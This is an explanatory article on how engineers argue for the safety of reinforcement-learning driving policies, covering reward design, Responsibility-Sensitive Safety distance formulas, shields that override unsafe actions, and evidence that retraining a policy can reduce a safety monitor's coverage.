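# Fixed behavioural constraints, constrained learning and run-time monitoring for driving policies trained by reinforcement learning

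## Why is it hard to show that a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning is safe?

An automated car needs software that selects, many times a second, what the car does next, such as holding its lane, braking for a pedestrian or pulling out to pass a lorry. Engineers have traditionally written this software by hand, as rules and control equations. In reinforcement learning, a training program instead runs many attempts at driving, mostly in simulation, gives each one a numerical score, and adjusts the software towards behaviour that scores well. The result is a driving policy, a learned function that maps the available information about the car's surroundings to a manoeuvre, a trajectory or a control command.

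Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Car Path Planning and Control*, counted 139 papers since 2016 on using reinforcement learning for behavioural decisions, such as when to overtake, and another 74 on using it for motion planning. But a good score in simulation does not show that a policy is safe enough for a public road, and it is weaker evidence of safety for a learned policy than for hand-written software.

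### Where the policy sits

An automated driving system works in four stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) take measurements. Perception software turns these into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and estimates where the car itself is. The decision and planning component then picks a manoeuvre and a path, and controllers turn the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Chen and colleagues combine the first two stages into one perception layer and call the others planning and control.

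A driving policy usually fills the "decide" link, and sometimes part of "act". Its input is an estimate, which may be wrong, and the machinery carries out its output imperfectly. A policy can therefore choose a manoeuvre that suits the estimated road but not the real one.

Developers train driving policies to avoid the limits of conventional planners and controllers. According to Chen and colleagues, developers of those systems set parameters by hand and tune them in simulation and on site, which takes a long time and has to start again in new settings. Control methods that treat the car as a linear system also struggle, because driving is strongly nonlinear. Newer work often starts from a model already trained on large amounts of recorded driving. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes how developers then fine-tune that model, by reinforcement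 learning or a related method, to suppress collisions.

Some designs use one network for the whole chain from camera image to steering angle. This makes the safety argument harder, because a network with a narrower task can be tested more specifically. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, point out that the requirements on a network that covers the whole chain stay abstract ("avoid collisions with other vehicles"), so they are difficult to turn into anything measurable.

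### One lane change

Suppose a car on a motorway has caught up with a slow lorry. The *state* is everything the policy receives at that moment, such as the car's own speed, the distance to the lorry, the gap in the left lane and the speed of the vehicle coming up behind in that lane. The *actions* are to stay, to pull out or to brake. Each action is followed by a *reward*, a number the designers have defined in advance, such as a small positive one for travelling at the desired speed and a large negative one for a collision. The *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the whole drive, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

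The mathematical frame for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule *P* for how one state leads to the next, a reward function *R* and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

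"Markov" refers to the assumption in *P* that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is a simplification on a motorway, where the car cannot measure whether the driver behind intends to let it in, and the best clue may be that driver's behaviour over the last ten seconds. Designers can add some history to the state, but not the driver's intentions.

In practice the policy is a neural network. The training program runs it through many simulated drives and adjusts its parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. Many algorithms add a second network, the critic, which estimates the expected return from a state and so provides feedback before the drive ends. Most of these algorithms learn from experience alone, without an explicit model of the car or the traffic.

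The reward is the only information in this scheme about what the designers want, so a poorly chosen reward can make a dangerous manoeuvre optimal. Suppose the car earns 1 point for each second at the desired speed and half a point for each second behind the lorry, and loses 100 points for a collision, which ends the run. Over ten seconds, ignoring the discount, staying behind the lorry earns 5 points and pulling out earns 10 if there is no collision. If pulling out causes an immediate collision with probability *p*, its expected return is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, which is more than 5 whenever *p* is below about 4.5 per cent. A policy that maximised this reward perfectly would therefore accept a risk of up to one crash in 22 lane changes. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers the threshold to about one in 2,000, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

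Published rewards are more elaborate but work the same way. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses a fixed penalty whenever a catastrophic event occurs and a graded signal at all other times. The paper also proves that each training update improves the policy, assuming that rewards are bounded, exploration is sufficient and the network's estimates are stable. The proof would not cover an infinite penalty, because rewards would then be unbounded. The improvement it guarantees is in expected return, which does not limit the number of collisions.

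*RefineDrive* (2026) goes further towards putting safety first. Its reward credits progress only if a trajectory passes three hard checks, on collisions, staying within the drivable area and time to collision. A trajectory that passes always scores higher than one that fails, so the trade-off in the lorry example no longer affects how individual trajectories are ranked. However, the reward ranks trajectories in a simulator during training, and the finished network can still produce a bad one on the road.

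### What engineers have to show

Car makers start with the whole vehicle rather than the policy, and analyse the hazards that could hurt somebody. They use this analysis to derive *safety goals*, which are top-level requirements such as "do not hit the vehicle ahead". These goals apply within an *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic the system is designed for. The ODD of a motorway system might be limited to divided roads, speeds up to 130 km/h and weather without snow. A narrow ODD reduces what engineers have to show, but the system has to recognise when the car is about to leave it.

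No single component can meet a safety goal by itself, so each component in the chain has to meet part of it. Burton and colleagues recommend defining these parts with *contracts*, in which a component guarantees a result if a stated assumption holds. In their example, a camera-based detector might guarantee to locate people from a certain distance, with a certain sideways accuracy and a certain rate of misses. One assumption might be that the car's speed and braking distance leave enough room to react to a person as close as 10 metres ahead. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second can stop within 10 metres only from about 33 km/h or less. Above that speed, the car may hit the person even if the detector meets its guarantee.

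Under such contracts, a driving policy relies on perception to report the gap in the left lane to within some error, and must in turn choose a manoeuvre that the brakes and tyres can carry out.

A *safety case* (Burton and colleagues say "assurance case") is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its top-level claim is split into sub-claims, each supported by tests, analyses or further assumptions. The 2017 paper deliberately makes a modest top-level claim, that the residual risk from the detector's insufficiencies is acceptable. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends an existing method for machine-learning safety cases to reinforcement learning. It also treats the setting as basic to the argument, because a safety argument about a learned component means little without the vehicle and the roads around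 it.

Regulators now ask for such arguments. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver. Three months earlier, a co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to minutes on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that its policy is safe, because there is no standard driving exam for the policy to pass.

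### When nothing is broken

A driving policy might pull out in front of a fast motorcycle because a memory cell failed and corrupted a number in the network. This is a *fault*, which means that a component deviated from its design. The policy could also make this mistake when every circuit works and the network computes exactly what it learned to compute, because training included too few motorcycles at that speed. This is a *functional insufficiency*, which means that the function is not good enough even though nothing is broken.

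The car industry has separate standards for malfunctions and for functional insufficiencies. ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, according to its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). ISO 21448, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance. According to ISO 21448, the older standard assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. ISO 21448 itself covers unexpected behaviour from decision-making algorithms, which it describes as a particular concern for machine learning.

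ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but it treats the two separately because their remedies differ. Spare processors and error-correcting memory protect against the corrupted number but not against the missing motorcycles, since two working processors running the same network will make the same mistake.

### The missing specification

An inspector of hand-written software can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves and check that the tests exercise it. Burton and colleagues argue that this does not work for learned functions. Their behaviour is stored in large matrices of numbers, and the coding guidelines and coverage measures of ISO 26262 provide no useful information about these matrices. There is also no detailed specification to check against, and the training data in effect takes its place.

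Correct behaviour is harder to specify for a driving policy than for a detector that finds people in images. An image either contains a person or doesn't, but nobody can attach a right answer to every traffic situation, because several manoeuvres may be fine and the merit of pulling out depends on what other drivers do afterwards. The reward and the simulator therefore serve together in place of a specification, and both are approximations. The policy's actions also affect which situations it meets next, so a small error can carry the car into states that were rare in training.

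Training data also under-represents dangerous cases, either because they seldom occur or because collecting them would be too risky. Burton and colleagues mention children who suddenly appear on the road and a car close to losing its grip, both of which the system has to handle correctly. Traffic also changes, and human drivers may adjust their habits once automated cars are among them.

Testing does not easily make up for these problems. A thousand simulated lane changes without a collision are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true collision rate of about 3 in 1,000, and that bound holds only if the simulator presents situations in the same proportions as the road. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of work in the open-source driving simulator CARLA, reports that simulated tests tend to leave out errors in steering and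 braking, and that coarse time steps hide failures that depend on timing. The review also finds that trained policies can behave unstably across traffic situations unless developers tune the reward finely, and that most approaches include no explicit safety mechanism and so offer no formal guarantee. Test drives on real roads avoid the simulator's errors, but Burton and colleagues do not think developers can drive enough hours before release to prove the required level of safety.

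### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed policy. A manufacturer can *freeze* the policy by fixing the network's parameters before release, so that every car runs the function that engineers tested, or it can let the policy keep learning on the road. Chen and colleagues consider continued learning an advantage of reinforcement learning, because some algorithms permit updates during operation and road conditions can change suddenly.

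It is very hard to make a safety case for a policy that keeps learning on the road, because the evidence describes the function as it was before it changed. Burton and colleagues distinguish central learning, where all cars receive the same update, from decentralised learning, where each car develops on its own. They write that any function that keeps training while driving must sit inside something that holds it within a safe envelope as it changes. That requires *invariants*, conditions that stay true at every moment whatever the learned part does. Decentralised learning on the road is the hardest case to validate unless engineers can deterministically define a sufficiently complete set of invariants. This is very demanding, because the set must cover every way in which the changing policy could violate a safety goal, including ways that nobody has yet seen.

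Developers can train a policy in simulation, freeze it and release it like any other software, although the 2017 paper treats reinforcement learning as a technique that adapts while driving. Industry and regulators have tended to favour freezing. When a UN working party discussed *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from the international motoring federation FIA, the car makers' representative backed the working party's view that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs approval again. When CLEPA and OICA, which represent suppliers and car makers, presented their *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) to the same body, another expert commended it for describing good practice in developing, testing, freezing and deploying software.

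Freezing the policy after training means that the safety case covers a policy that no longer changes. It does not supply the missing specification, and it adds a slower problem, because the policy cannot adapt as traffic changes.

Engineers have three main ways to compensate for what they cannot specify. They can write fixed behavioural constraints before release, such as a minimum following distance, and have ordinary software block any action that would break one. Constrained learning changes the training itself. The program still maximises reward, but it must keep measured quantities, such as the rate of near-collisions, below set limits, so designers state how much danger they will tolerate instead of choosing a penalty for each crash. Run-time monitoring leaves the policy unchanged and checks, while the car drives, whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. In the lane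 change, a fixed constraint would stop the car from pulling out into too small a gap, and constrained learning would make the policy less likely to choose that action. If fog cut the range at which the sensors can detect an approaching motorcycle, a monitor would register this and switch to a fallback, such as slowing down behind the lorry.

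## What does a fixed behavioural constraint guarantee, and how is it imposed on a learned policy?

Engineers can work out on paper what a fixed behavioural constraint such as "stay at least 40 metres behind the car ahead" guarantees, whatever the neural network has learned.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed the best-known set of such constraints for cars, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted a guarantee that does not depend on test mileage. By their estimate, human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. They think the public would expect automated cars to do a thousand times better, and that showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles. Those miles would have to be driven again after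 changing one line of the planning software and, by the same logic, after another round of training.

RSS does not promise that the car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a full motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is to stay parked. RSS aims instead for a car that never causes an accident and makes up for the reasonable mistakes of others. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors took this standard from the "duty of care" in the law of negligence, which asks people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turn it into five rules:

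1. Do not run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Do not cut in so closely that the other driver cannot respond.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, even when the law is on your side.
4. Slow down where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

A driving instructor might give the same rules, but RSS adds a formula for each one. The first rule has the simplest formula.

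### The minimum following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case covered by RSS, the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is speeding up. The rear car keeps accelerating for its whole response time and then brakes only gently. A gap long enough for this case is also long enough for any milder one.

Let *v_r* and *v_f* be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ the response time. The rear car accelerates at up to *a*_accel during the response time and afterwards brakes at *a*_min or harder. The front car brakes at *a*_max at most. The minimum safe distance is then

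$$d_{\min}=\left[\,v_r\,\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^{2}+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^{2}}{2a_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^{2}}{2a_{\max}}\,\right]_{+}$$

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

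For example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, covering 10.25 metres and reaching 21 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 21²/8, or 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres. The rear car therefore travels 40.4 metres further than the front car, so the minimum gap is 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

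Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the rear car is never slower than the front car in this scenario, so the gap is smallest when both have stopped.

RSS also defines a *proper response* for the rear car when the gap falls below the minimum. During the response time, the car must not accelerate at more than 2 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops and the gap is still too short, it must not set off.

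### What the proof covers

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead is by induction over time. The car starts to drive only when the gap is safe, and the cars cannot touch while the gap stays safe. When the gap first drops below the minimum, the car begins the proper response, and the minimum is by definition long enough for that response to end without contact. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops and waits. In both cases the same argument then applies again, so the proof covers a drive of any length.

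The proof applies only if the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s² and does not reverse, and the rear car responds within half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The measured distance and both speeds must also be correct, since this part of the model assumes accurate perception. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² and the rear car hits it, the front driver would be responsible under RSS, but the rear car would still have violated the safety goal "do not hit the vehicle ahead".

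For roads with several lanes, RSS also derives a safe sideways distance in the same way. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that was following another in its lane has to brake, while cars that were side by side have to stop moving towards each other.

This covers the lane change behind the lorry. Suppose the car is travelling at 22 m/s and a motorcycle approaches in the left lane at 35 m/s. If the car pulls out, the motorcycle becomes the rear vehicle, and the formula with the same parameter values requires a gap of about 150 metres. If the motorcycle is 100 metres back, pulling out would create a dangerous situation, and RSS would require the car to stop its sideways movement.

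Further definitions cover junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. At a blind corner, a car may assume that hidden traffic keeps below some speed limit. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors then prove a second result, that no collisions can happen if every road user follows the complete set of rules. This shows that the rules never contradict one another, but it has little bearing on roads where many drivers break them. The car can check each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest of the resulting limits, which saves computing time.

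*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the lengthways part of the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, so a computer has checked that part. The paper also translates the verified model into Python in steps that preserve the proof, which removes one common source of mismatch between a theorem and the software meant to implement it.

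### How a shield works

RSS does not specify how the car chooses its manoeuvres, so engineers can enforce it on a learned policy without looking inside the network. The component that enforces it is called a shield. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two places for a shield. A pre-shield removes unsafe options before the policy chooses, a technique also called action masking. A post-shield replaces the policy's choice if it is unsafe.

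In the lane change, one cycle of a post-shield might run as follows:

1. The policy proposes to start pulling out during the next 0.4 seconds.
2. The shield works out where the car would then be and where every other vehicle could be.
3. From that position it looks for a fallback, such as braking in the new lane, that brings the car to a safe state without hitting anything.
4. If it finds one, it passes the action on and stores the fallback.
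5. If it does not, it corrects the action to the nearest one that does leave a fallback, perhaps a later or slower move. If no such action exists, it replaces the proposal with the fallback it stored in the previous cycle.

A simpler shield that checks only whether the proposed action itself causes a collision can allow an action that makes a later collision unavoidable. Suppose the car is doing 30 m/s, a stationary queue is 60 metres ahead, and the policy proposes to hold its speed for 0.4 seconds. The shield would allow this because the car covers only 12 metres and hits nothing. But the car is then 48 metres from the queue, and braking at 8 m/s² from that speed takes 56 metres.

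The check has to find a new fallback for every action the shield passes, because the stored one starts from a position and speed that the car will no longer have. This gives an inductive argument much like the one for RSS. If a fallback exists now, and the shield only passes actions that leave another one, then a fallback always exists, however bad the policy's proposals are. The argument fails if another vehicle does something that the shield's prediction ruled out, or if the check takes too long.

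A shield only has to deal with the car's current situation, and its guarantee still holds after the policy is updated because the proof did not rely on the old policy. Verifying the finished policy before release would instead require engineers to determine every traffic situation that could occur, check the policy in each one, and start again after every update. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, considers such verification infeasible for many such tasks.

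### Three ways to make the check

Searching every possible future is infeasible. With 12 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 62 billion sequences, before counting what other drivers might do. Each of the following methods avoids this search in a different way.

A *reachable set* contains every state that a vehicle could get into within a given time. The software computes with whole sets of possible futures instead of following them one by one. Wang and Althoff, at the Technical University of Munich, used reachable sets to build the shield described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*. The shield first computes everywhere that other vehicles could be during the next two seconds, given their physical limits and the traffic rules. It then computes an *invariably safe set*, which contains states from which the car can remain safe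 indefinitely. This set is based mainly on a following distance very similar to that of RSS, except that the car does not accelerate during its reaction time.

Next, the shield computes where the car itself could go and subtracts the space that others may occupy. An optimiser then looks for the control inputs *u* that are closest to the policy's proposal *u*^RL:

$$\min_{u}\;\sum_{k}\left\lVert u_k-u^{\text{RL}}_k\right\rVert^{2}$$

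The resulting trajectory must stay inside the remaining space for the two seconds and end in the invariably safe set. A proposal that satisfies these conditions passes unchanged. Wang and Althoff call the result "legal safety" because it depends on other drivers obeying traffic law. When the software detects a violation, it drops or loosens the corresponding assumption.

A *control barrier function* compresses the future into a single number. The designer chooses a function *h* of the state *x* that is zero or positive wherever the car is safe. The shield then permits only actions *u* that satisfy

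$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \alpha>0$$

This allows *h* to fall quickly far from the boundary, but only slowly near it and not at all at *h* = 0. If the inequality holds at all times, *h* never drops below its starting value multiplied by *e*^(−α*t*), so a car that starts safe stays safe.

For example, let *h* be the gap to the car ahead minus the distance covered in two seconds. With both cars at 20 m/s, a gap of 45 metres and α = 0.5 per second, *h* is 5 metres and the inequality allows an acceleration of at most 1.25 m/s². At a gap of 40 metres, it allows no acceleration. This check takes very little computation because the shield evaluates one inequality instead of predicting two seconds of traffic.

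Choosing *h* is the hard part. If a vehicle doing 2 m/s pulls out 40 metres ahead, the same inequality requires braking at 9 m/s². A car that can manage only 8 m/s² then has no permitted action, although steady braking at a little over 4 m/s² would prevent the collision. Designers need a function for which, in every state that counts as safe, some available action satisfies the inequality. The gap minus the RSS distance has this property, because braking at 4 m/s² keeps it from shrinking even while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². Könighofer and colleagues also describe a method that computes barrier functions automatically, but it produces only functions of a simple linear form, which must be overly cautious to be safe.

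*Online model checking* models traffic in discrete steps and searches the model for a path to an unsafe state. FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, which Duong Dinh Tran and colleagues presented at the ABZ conference in 2025, describes a shield of this kind. The policy ranks the actions from best to worst. The shield updates its model with the current positions and speeds, then checks the actions in that order, looking for a counterexample to the claim that each is safe. It executes the first action for which it finds none.

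Könighofer and colleagues review an earlier online method that has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits systems that can pause for the answer, which a car on a motorway cannot do. Tran's shield avoids this problem by searching only as far as the next verification cycle. A search that short cannot show that a fallback exists later on, so the safety margin has to come from the shield's rule that the time to collision with any other vehicle must never fall below two seconds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so for a car approaching a stationary queue at 30 m/s the limit is 60 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road would stop the car in 56 metres, just within the limit, but on a wet road the car would need more than 60 metres.

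| Method | What the shield computes | Where the longer-term guarantee comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | All positions the vehicles could reach in the next two seconds | The trajectory must end in an invariably safe set |
| Control barrier function | One inequality for the current state | The choice of *h* |
| Online model checking | Paths through a discrete model up to the next cycle | The margin in the rule, here two seconds to collision |

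### Early tests, from Honda, Surrey and Ford

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a pre-shield at the Honda Research Institute on turns at a junction without signs or lights. The policy could wait or set off with one of three accelerations. The shield predicted the path of every other car, assuming constant speed, and added a margin that grew over time to form a region around each path. It blocked any action that would make the car's own predicted path overlap one of these regions.

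Each network trained on 20,000 simulated attempts without a collision. The smallest distance to another car was 4 metres. The learned policies did much better than a purely rule-based driver that used larger margins. The shield excluded dangerous gaps, and the policies learned which safe gap to take. For example, they learned to wait a little longer in light traffic and take the first opportunity in heavy traffic.

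The guarantee behind these results is only probabilistic. If the safety margin is *k* standard deviations of the prediction error, Isele and colleagues bound the chance that another car leaves it on the dangerous side by

$$p\;\le\;\frac{1}{2k^{2}}$$

A margin of three standard deviations bounds the risk at 5.6 per cent per car. Isele and colleagues lower this bound by assuming that other drivers also steer away from trouble. In their worked example, this raises the effective margin to about 7.6 standard deviations and lowers the bound to about 0.9 per cent. The true risk may be far smaller, because the inequality they use is loose. But a bound of nearly one in a hundred is too weak to support a safety case when the human benchmark is one fatal accident in a million hours. The proof also excludes hostile drivers, and the simulated traffic contained none. Isele and colleagues ran one trained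 network at a real T-junction in Mountain View, California, but they measured distance and braking only in simulation.

*Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) studies a simpler task, following one car in one lane. Its "safety cages" are two braking rules. The first uses headway, the time the car needs to cover the gap at its current speed. Braking starts at a headway of 1.6 seconds and reaches full strength at 0.5 seconds. The second rule uses time to collision, with corresponding thresholds of 2.5 seconds and 1 second. The car applies the strongest braking commanded by either rule or by the policy.

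Both rules are necessary because time to collision alone misses a common danger. Two cars driving bumper to bumper at the same speed have an infinite time to collision because the gap between them isn't shrinking, but if the front car brakes, the rear car hits it. The two-second rule in Tran's shield would, on its own, also permit such tailgating.

During 5,000 training episodes, the policy without cages collided 30 times and the policy with cages never did. Kuutti and colleagues then switched the cages off and tested each finished policy in 120 runs, about ten hours of driving. Neither of the two full-sized networks collided, and the one trained with cages kept a slightly larger minimum headway, 1.69 seconds against 1.53. They also trained two small networks with deliberately poor settings. The one trained without cages crashed in all 120 runs, while the one trained with them never crashed.

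These tests show that a shield can help a policy to learn. They provide less evidence about how safe a car with active cages would be, because that evidence comes only from the training run. The cages also have no proof of safety. With both cars at 20 m/s, they intervene only once the gap falls to 32 metres, well below the 40.4 metres that RSS requires under the parameter values used above.

*Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Ford built the shield into training for lane changes. The policy chose among 12 combinations of braking, accelerating and changing lane. A short safety check compared the gap to nearby vehicles with a minimum that depended on relative speed, and it could refuse or abort a lane change. Whenever the check rejected an action, the car carried out a safe one instead, and the training program stored the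 rejected action as if it had led to a collision, so the policy could learn from it without crashing. Nageshrao and colleagues kept the check active after training because a trained network may still occasionally pick an unsafe action. They moved on to control barrier functions because they found that hand-written rules could be too cautious and covered only the situations their designers had thought of.

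### Reachability on recorded traffic

Wang and Althoff cut drone recordings of traffic on German motorways into 2,816 scenarios of 40 seconds each. In each scenario, they replaced one recorded vehicle with their own car, whose task was to reach the original vehicle's final position.

They first tested the shield with random actions instead of a learned policy. This is a severe test because the actions are not chosen to avoid collisions. The car caused no collisions. It reached its goal in 24 per cent of scenarios and ran out of time in 47 per cent. In about 18 per cent, the shield could find no safe trajectory from the starting position. The remaining 11.5 per cent ended in collisions that other vehicles caused.

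That last figure does not estimate what would happen on a real road, because the other vehicles replay paths recorded by a drone and cannot react to a car that was not there during filming. Some will therefore drive into it where a human driver would have braked. The figure does show what "legal safety" does not cover, since each of these crashes is compatible with the guarantee.

Wang and Althoff removed the scenarios that began in a longitudinally unsafe position and trained a policy on 70 per cent of the remaining 2,352. With the shield, the policy never caused a collision or left the road during training, and it learned much faster than an unshielded one. An unshielded policy with the same vehicle model crashed or left the road almost every time in the first third of its training.

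They also compared their reachability-based shield with a barrier-function method that Wang had published earlier. As they lengthened the planning horizon from 0.04 to 4 seconds, the barrier method led to more and more unsafe outcomes, while the reachability method led to none. One reason is that the barrier method assumed vehicles ahead would brake hard in their own lanes, and did not allow for one of them changing lane. Wang had also designed it for a single time step and had to adapt it for longer horizons. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for set-based prediction than against barrier functions in general.

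The shield is not yet fast enough. It is supposed to produce a new plan every 400 milliseconds, but the check took 473 milliseconds on average on a server processor. Wang and Althoff expect to save time by removing the Python parts of their prototype. An average below 400 milliseconds would still not be enough, because the shield also has to finish on time in the busiest traffic. When a check comes too late, the car can continue with the stored fallback, so it remains safe but may brake unnecessarily.

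Tran and colleagues tested their model-checking shield on simulated motorways with one and three lanes, using several trained policies. FOMAAD reports that the shield prevented collisions and reduced the distance travelled only slightly. As in the other studies, the simulated vehicles behaved much as the shield's model assumed, so the results confirm that the checks work when their assumptions hold.

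### A better policy can weaken its safety monitor

Instead of these shields, many designs use a simpler, separate emergency braking function that monitors for obstacles. There is no proof that it will always work, so engineers measure how often it succeeds. An obvious way to build the safety argument is to test the policy and the monitor separately. If the policy alone would crash once in 1,000 kilometres and the monitor prevents 90 per cent of such crashes, the car should crash once in 10,000 kilometres. By this reasoning, further training that makes the policy safer should also make the car safer.

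Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed that this can be wrong. They trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions at successive stages, C1 to C5. Their monitor used lidar instead of the policy's sensors. It tracked objects ahead, compared their distance with the braking distance, and triggered an emergency stop. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios in four kinds of traffic, first without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. Then they replayed the same drives with the monitor and enabled its brakes two seconds before each crash. The monitor could therefore prevent crashes but never cause one. This overstates its benefit, because unnecessary hard braking on real roads can lead to rear-end collisions.

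Between C2 and C5 the policy itself improved a great deal, and yet the car as a whole got worse:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, policy alone (C2 → C5) | Share of crashes prevented by the monitor (C2 → C5) | Crashes per km with the monitor (C2 → C5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
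| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The first row shows how this happens. With C2, the monitor prevented 0.38 of the 0.50 crashes per kilometre and 0.12 got through. With C5, it prevented only about 0.165, but slightly more than 0.12 still got through. Training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and had not reduced the ones it could not prevent.

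Averaged over the four kinds of traffic, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's success rate with C2 still held for C5 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low.

Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect exists, and do not claim that it is common. That proof is enough to rule out a safety argument that assumes the effect does not exist. Their car crashed every few kilometres, far more often than anything a manufacturer would release, so we cannot infer the size of the effect in a mature system from their result. They conclude that engineers have to test the policy and the monitor together after every change to the policy, which is much more work than testing each part once.

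A shield with a proof offers a stronger guarantee, because it holds for any policy as long as the proof's premises are true. But the premises will sometimes be false, for instance when a driver ahead brakes harder than the formula allows. How often that leads to a crash depends on how the policy drives, especially how often it drives at the limit of what the shield permits. For those cases engineers must again rely on measured success rates, which retraining can change.

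This also affects policies trained on their shields' interventions, as in the Surrey and Ford studies, because such training teaches a policy to avoid exactly the situations that its shield recognises. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using a monitor's alerts in this way would worsen the loss of coverage, but leave the question to future experiments.

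## Can such constraints be written tightly enough to guarantee the safety goals?

The proof behind the 40.4-metre following distance relies on chosen braking figures. Whether that distance guarantees "do not hit the vehicle ahead" on a real road depends on how well those figures and the rest of the model match that road. More cautious figures would fit more roads but make the car less useful.

### Two tests of tightness

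Let *C* be the set of behaviours that a constraint permits and *G* the set of behaviours that meet the safety goal. A constraint is tight enough if it passes two tests:

1. Every permitted behaviour meets the goal, so *C* lies entirely inside *G*.
2. In every ordinary traffic situation within the ODD, *C* still contains some behaviour that gets the car to its destination at a reasonable pace.

Each test is easy to pass alone, the first by keeping the car parked and the second by imposing no constraint. Tightening a constraint removes behaviours from *C*, which can only make the first test easier to pass and the second harder.

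This matters because a safe distance depends partly on things the car cannot measure, including the brakes of both cars, the surface under each tyre and what the driver ahead is about to do. A constraint therefore cannot exactly follow the line between safe and dangerous behaviour. Two situations can produce identical sensor readings but need different distances, and a constraint that passes the first test has to use the longer distance in both.

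In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated how the minimum gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) depends on how hard each can brake. Intel, which owned Mobileye, supported the work. If the rear car can brake at 0.6*g* or more and the front car at 1*g* or less, where *g* is 9.8 m/s², the minimum gap is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and may manage only 0.05*g*, while the front car has excellent grip, the gap is 727 metres. A single minimum gap for all conditions would therefore have to be 727 metres. Assuming cars five metres long, a lane carries about 120 cars an hour at that spacing, compared with about 1,980 at 40.5 metres.

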